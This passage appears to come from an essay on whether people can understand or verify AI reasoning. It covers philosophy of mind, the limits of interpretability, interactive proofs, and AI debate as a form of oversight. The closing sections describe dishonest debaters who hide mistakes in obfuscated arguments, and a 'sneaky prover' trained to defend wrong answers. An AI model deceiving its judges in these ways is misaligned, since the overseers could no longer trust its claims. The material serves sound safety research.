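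Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Brains and computers are both universal, so each can carry out any computation the other can, given enough time and memory. If our brains lack something that no amount of speed or memory could replace, then part of the world has no explanation, a view Deutsch considers as arbitrary as belief in the supernatural. He also guesses that any true AI would be a universal explainer, so it would not differ in kind from a person.

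The second half of the dilemma assumes that whatever people cannot explain has no explanation. McGinn denies this. He thinks consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that a different kind of mind might grasp.

One objection to the first half is that carrying out every step of a computation isn't the same as understanding the whole. A person could in principle run a language model with 100 billion weights using pencil and paper, though at one operation per second each token would take more than 6,000 years. If the model was answering a question in Chinese, a person who didn't read Chinese would finish without knowing what the question was. One participant in the forum discussion says that as a young child they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic with no idea why they were doing it.

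A defender of Deutsch might say that the person and the paper together have the understanding. That could be right, but it would do little to help someone who wanted to know what an AI system was doing, because by the same reasoning a person and an AI system together already understand whatever the system understands.

Another participant says that Deutsch isn't equating explanation with computation, since he treats being a universal explainer as a further ability. This reading protects his conclusion but weakens the argument for it, because the mathematical theory of computation shows that people can carry out any computation, while no comparable theory shows that they can explain everything. The nine-year-olds in Nagel's analogy could follow a simple program with pencil and paper, so computational universality isn't enough for understanding.

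The best evidence for Deutsch's view is historical. Human brains have probably changed little in tens of thousands of years, but people have gone from making stone tools to discovering general relativity. Nobody could have predicted this from how people lived 40,000 years ago. This history suggests that human limits are much further away than they seem at any given time, but not that there are none.

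Deutsch and Nagel may also disagree about who counts as human. If surgeons gradually added hardware to someone's brain, that person might come to understand things that nobody understands today. Deutsch could treat the hardware as one more tool. On Edward's reading of Nagel, a person with vastly improved mental faculties would no longer be one of "us", so their success would not show that people like us could understand the same things.

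### Whether an alien way of thinking could be untranslatable

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) doubts that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. Philosophers often say that different cultures or scientific theories organise the world through different conceptual schemes. Davidson takes a scheme to be a language, or a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language we could not translate at all.

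Davidson says this language would have to be "largely true but not translatable" to count as a rival way of describing the world. But to say what makes a foreign sentence true, we have to translate it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. Davidson concludes that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation, so we could never have grounds for calling an untranslatable language largely true.

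He also considers a chain of languages in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have reason to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

Local failures of translation are easier to make sense of, because we can translate everything around them and see where the gap is. But even then, Davidson says, we have no principle for deciding whether a speaker has different concepts or just different beliefs. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, they may have misidentified the boat, or they may use the word "yawl" differently.

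This argument makes it doubtful that we could ever recognise an AI system whose thinking was entirely alien to ours. It's less relevant to the cases that worry people in practice. AlphaZero and its human students share the board, the pieces, the rules and many concepts, so an idea of AlphaZero's that grandmasters could not learn would be a gap within a largely shared understanding of chess. Researchers can also identify a representation inside a network without first translating it, because they don't have to treat the network's activations as sentences.

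Edward's chess example illustrates another limit of the argument. Even if people could express every truth in their own language, some might be too complicated for them to follow.

### Theories that work but never feel intuitive

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accept that some theories may never make intuitive sense to people, but deny that this puts those theories out of reach. They distinguish representing part of the world correctly from feeling that one grasps it.

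A theory can make intuitive sense to people without being true, and they can use a true theory without finding it intuitive. Ptolemy's astronomy made intuitive sense for centuries, but it was false. Quantum mechanics says that a particle can be in two places at once, which perhaps nobody can picture, yet physicists can solve its equations and predict what particles will do. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn wrongly concludes from our bafflement about consciousness that people can never find the true theory of it. They add that this refutes his argument but does not show that every idea is within human reach.

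Their distinction fits the tests of understanding well. A physicist who can predict new results, apply the theory to a new device and derive one part of it from another understands quantum mechanics, whether or not it ever feels natural. So people could learn to use an AI system's concept even if it always seemed strange to them.

But the distinction shouldn't lead us to count too little as understanding. Vlerick and Boudry require a connected web of representations, so having a correct text isn't enough. On 20 November 2026, anyone could download a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody understood it in that sense.

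Vlerick and Boudry also give conditions that help separate closure from other obstacles. The cause must be a limitation of the mind, and the theory must be out of reach in principle, however much time and money people have. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this isn't closure because no other mind in our position could either. Failing to find a rule behind a table of random digits isn't closure either, because there is no rule to find.

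### Counting properties and descriptions

A mathematical argument seems more decisive, because there are far more possible distinctions than short descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues use this kind of argument to show how much room there is for xeno-representations, which are distinctions that a model uses but people have no adequate concept for.

Suppose part of a network has 20 units, each either on or off. Together they have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. A property is any way of dividing these states into those that have it and those that don't. Each state can either have the property or lack it, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible properties.

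Suppose a description can be at most 1,000 bits long. There are fewer than 2^1,001 such descriptions, so almost every property lacks one. Allowing longer descriptions doesn't help much. A list of "yes" or "no" for each of the 1,048,576 states can specify any property, but it takes 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one property in 1,000 has a description at least 11 bits shorter than this list.

Pierucci and colleagues also give an infinite version. If activations were continuous, there would be more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties would have no finite description. But real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of states and only the finite version applies.

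The count covers every way of dividing up the states, and most of these are arbitrary. A network's size also limits which properties it can use. Suppose another unit multiplies the value of each of the 20 units by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the 20 weights and the threshold take 8 bits each, the whole rule takes 168 bits, so the unit can draw at most 2¹⁶⁸ distinctions, each with a short description. Nearly all the properties in the count are therefore as unavailable to this unit as to a human reader.

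The same reasoning applies to a whole model. A billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes. The weights and the program that runs the model completely describe every distinction it draws, so a model cannot use a distinction that has no finite description. It could use one whose shortest description is far too long for anyone to read. The difficulty would then be the length of the description, or the lack of a simple rule in the subject, and would not be evidence of a concept that human minds cannot form.

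### Whether an explanation can be both accurate and comprehensible

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy claims that some decisions made by advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that, for some decisions, no human will be able to fully understand any completely accurate explanation.

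His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the weights is accurate but useless, since it just copies the model. An explanation that includes only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. No method can shorten every possible string of bits without losing information, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. If a useful explanation has to be a shorter version of the model that loses nothing relevant, some decisions won't have a useful explanation. An AI system could make only decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy thinks it would then sometimes have to reject the best decision.

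The theorem shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but not that the string behind any particular mortgage decision is one of them. Many trained networks contain a lot of regularity, including those that add numbers on a clock.

A short explanation can also be completely accurate if it answers a narrower question. The bank might tell an applicant, "We would have approved you if your income had been £3,000 higher and everything else had been the same." The applicant can use that without knowing anything about the other 99 facts. It doesn't explain how the bank treats other people, so a regulator looking for discrimination would need a different explanation.

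Yampolskiy is right that shorter explanations leave things out. This matters if nobody knows what is missing, as when GPT-6 Astra's reasoning left out the patient's opinion.

His second claim rests partly on how long an explanation can be. He says that a chess program could fully explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If Black has two possible replies each time, this proof has 2,048 lines, and with three replies it has 177,147. People could still check the proof with a computer or look for a pattern in it. The proof would show why the move is good, but not how the program found it.

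He also argues that some concepts need more intelligence than any person has, and predicts a barrier at an IQ of about 250 because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people and doesn't measure how difficult a concept is, so it can't show where such a barrier would be. The rest of the argument depends on comparing us with young children, who are told a story about a stork when they ask where babies come from, though most of them understand the real answer a few years later. Like Nagel's analogy, this comparison makes a limit plausible without showing that there is one.

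### How hard it is to find a circuit

Other formal results concern interpretability itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how long it takes to find the circuit responsible for a particular behaviour.

The obvious way to find a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is to test every possible set of components. A network with 60 components has about 10¹⁸ sets, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need 36 years. Each extra component doubles that time. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of this task, such as finding the smallest such circuit, are NP-hard or harder. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no algorithm can solve every case of such problems efficiently. For many versions, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient methods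 that guarantee a nearly correct answer.

These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, but the networks people actually train may not be among them. A computer program settled the problem about coloured Pythagorean triples by solving a huge logic puzzle of a type that is also NP-hard in general. It succeeded because that puzzle had structure it could exploit, and trained networks may have useful structure too. Researchers can also accept a circuit that works well but isn't the smallest, and Adolfi and colleagues found that some more modest questions about circuits have efficient algorithms.

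The results apply to machines as much as to people, so they don't show that an AI system could find an explanation that is inaccessible to humans. They also concern finding a circuit rather than understanding it. Someone who found the right circuit by chance might be able to explain it in a paragraph, or might have no idea what it does.

### Checking a claim without understanding it

Even if some ideas are beyond people, people may still be able to check claims that depend on them. Computer scientists have studied this kind of checking since the 1980s through interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

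In a common illustration, a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then has to say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have a one in 1,048,576 chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls differ, but still doesn't know what red looks like.

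Researchers could test a machine's concept in a similar way, by shuffling examples and asking the system to sort them again. Consistent answers would be good evidence that the system was drawing a real distinction, but it might not be the distinction the system described, just as the friend could be telling the balls apart by a tiny scratch.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can check much more than this. A verifier limited to fairly quick calculations can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a very large board. The verifier asks random questions, and a dishonest prover would almost certainly fail at least one of them. The verifier then knows who wins but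 may have learned nothing about how to play.

These methods need a question with an exact mathematical definition, and the prover has to do an enormous amount of work. They therefore suit games and formal systems better than questions such as whether a medical treatment is safe. Machine reasoning may be hardest to understand in constructed domains, but people can also verify the most there without understanding it.

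### Debate between models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that might also work for less exact questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

A long sum shows how this can help a weak judge. Suppose one system, the claimant, gives a total for a list of 1,048,576 numbers, and another, the critic, disputes it:

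1. The claimant gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the total.
2. The critic chooses the half whose subtotal it thinks is wrong.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until only one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

If the original total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong at every stage, so an honest critic can always lead the judge to a number that doesn't match. If the total is right, an honest claimant can defend every subtotal. The judge only has to do 20 additions and look up one number. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides argue as well as possible, debate lets a limited judge settle the same large class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs.

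The critic in this example can find the wrong half by adding up the numbers. In other subjects, a dishonest debater might make a long argument containing a mistake that even an honest expert can't locate. Barnes and Christiano (2020) saw this happen when people debated physics problems, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules so that an honest debater could win without doing vastly more work than a dishonest one. Their proof assumes that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is to be correct, which might not hold for a long chain of reasoning.

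### Experiments with weaker judges

Khan and colleagues tested debate with human and AI judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a language model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but they could see quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When a weaker language model was the judge, debate raised its accuracy from 48% to 76%.

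These are large gains, but the judges lacked information rather than ability. Any of them could have understood the story by reading it. Debate might help much less when judges have all the information and still can't follow it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues included tasks of that kind, such as mathematics and logic questions where no text was hidden from the judges. The judges were weaker language models, and they did better after a debate than after hearing from a single model that was assigned an answer to argue for, sometimes a wrong one. But debate clearly improved on judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see. On the other tasks, the results were mixed.

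People also bring their own opinions to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with different prior beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. Their judgements were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from a single system. An ordinary adult could understand these claims too.

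Training can also help the side arguing for a wrong answer, as it did with the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues. A person who checks a claim without understanding it may not know whether it came from a helpful model or a sneaky one. A harder test of debate would use questions that people still get wrong after plenty of time to study everything the debaters can see.
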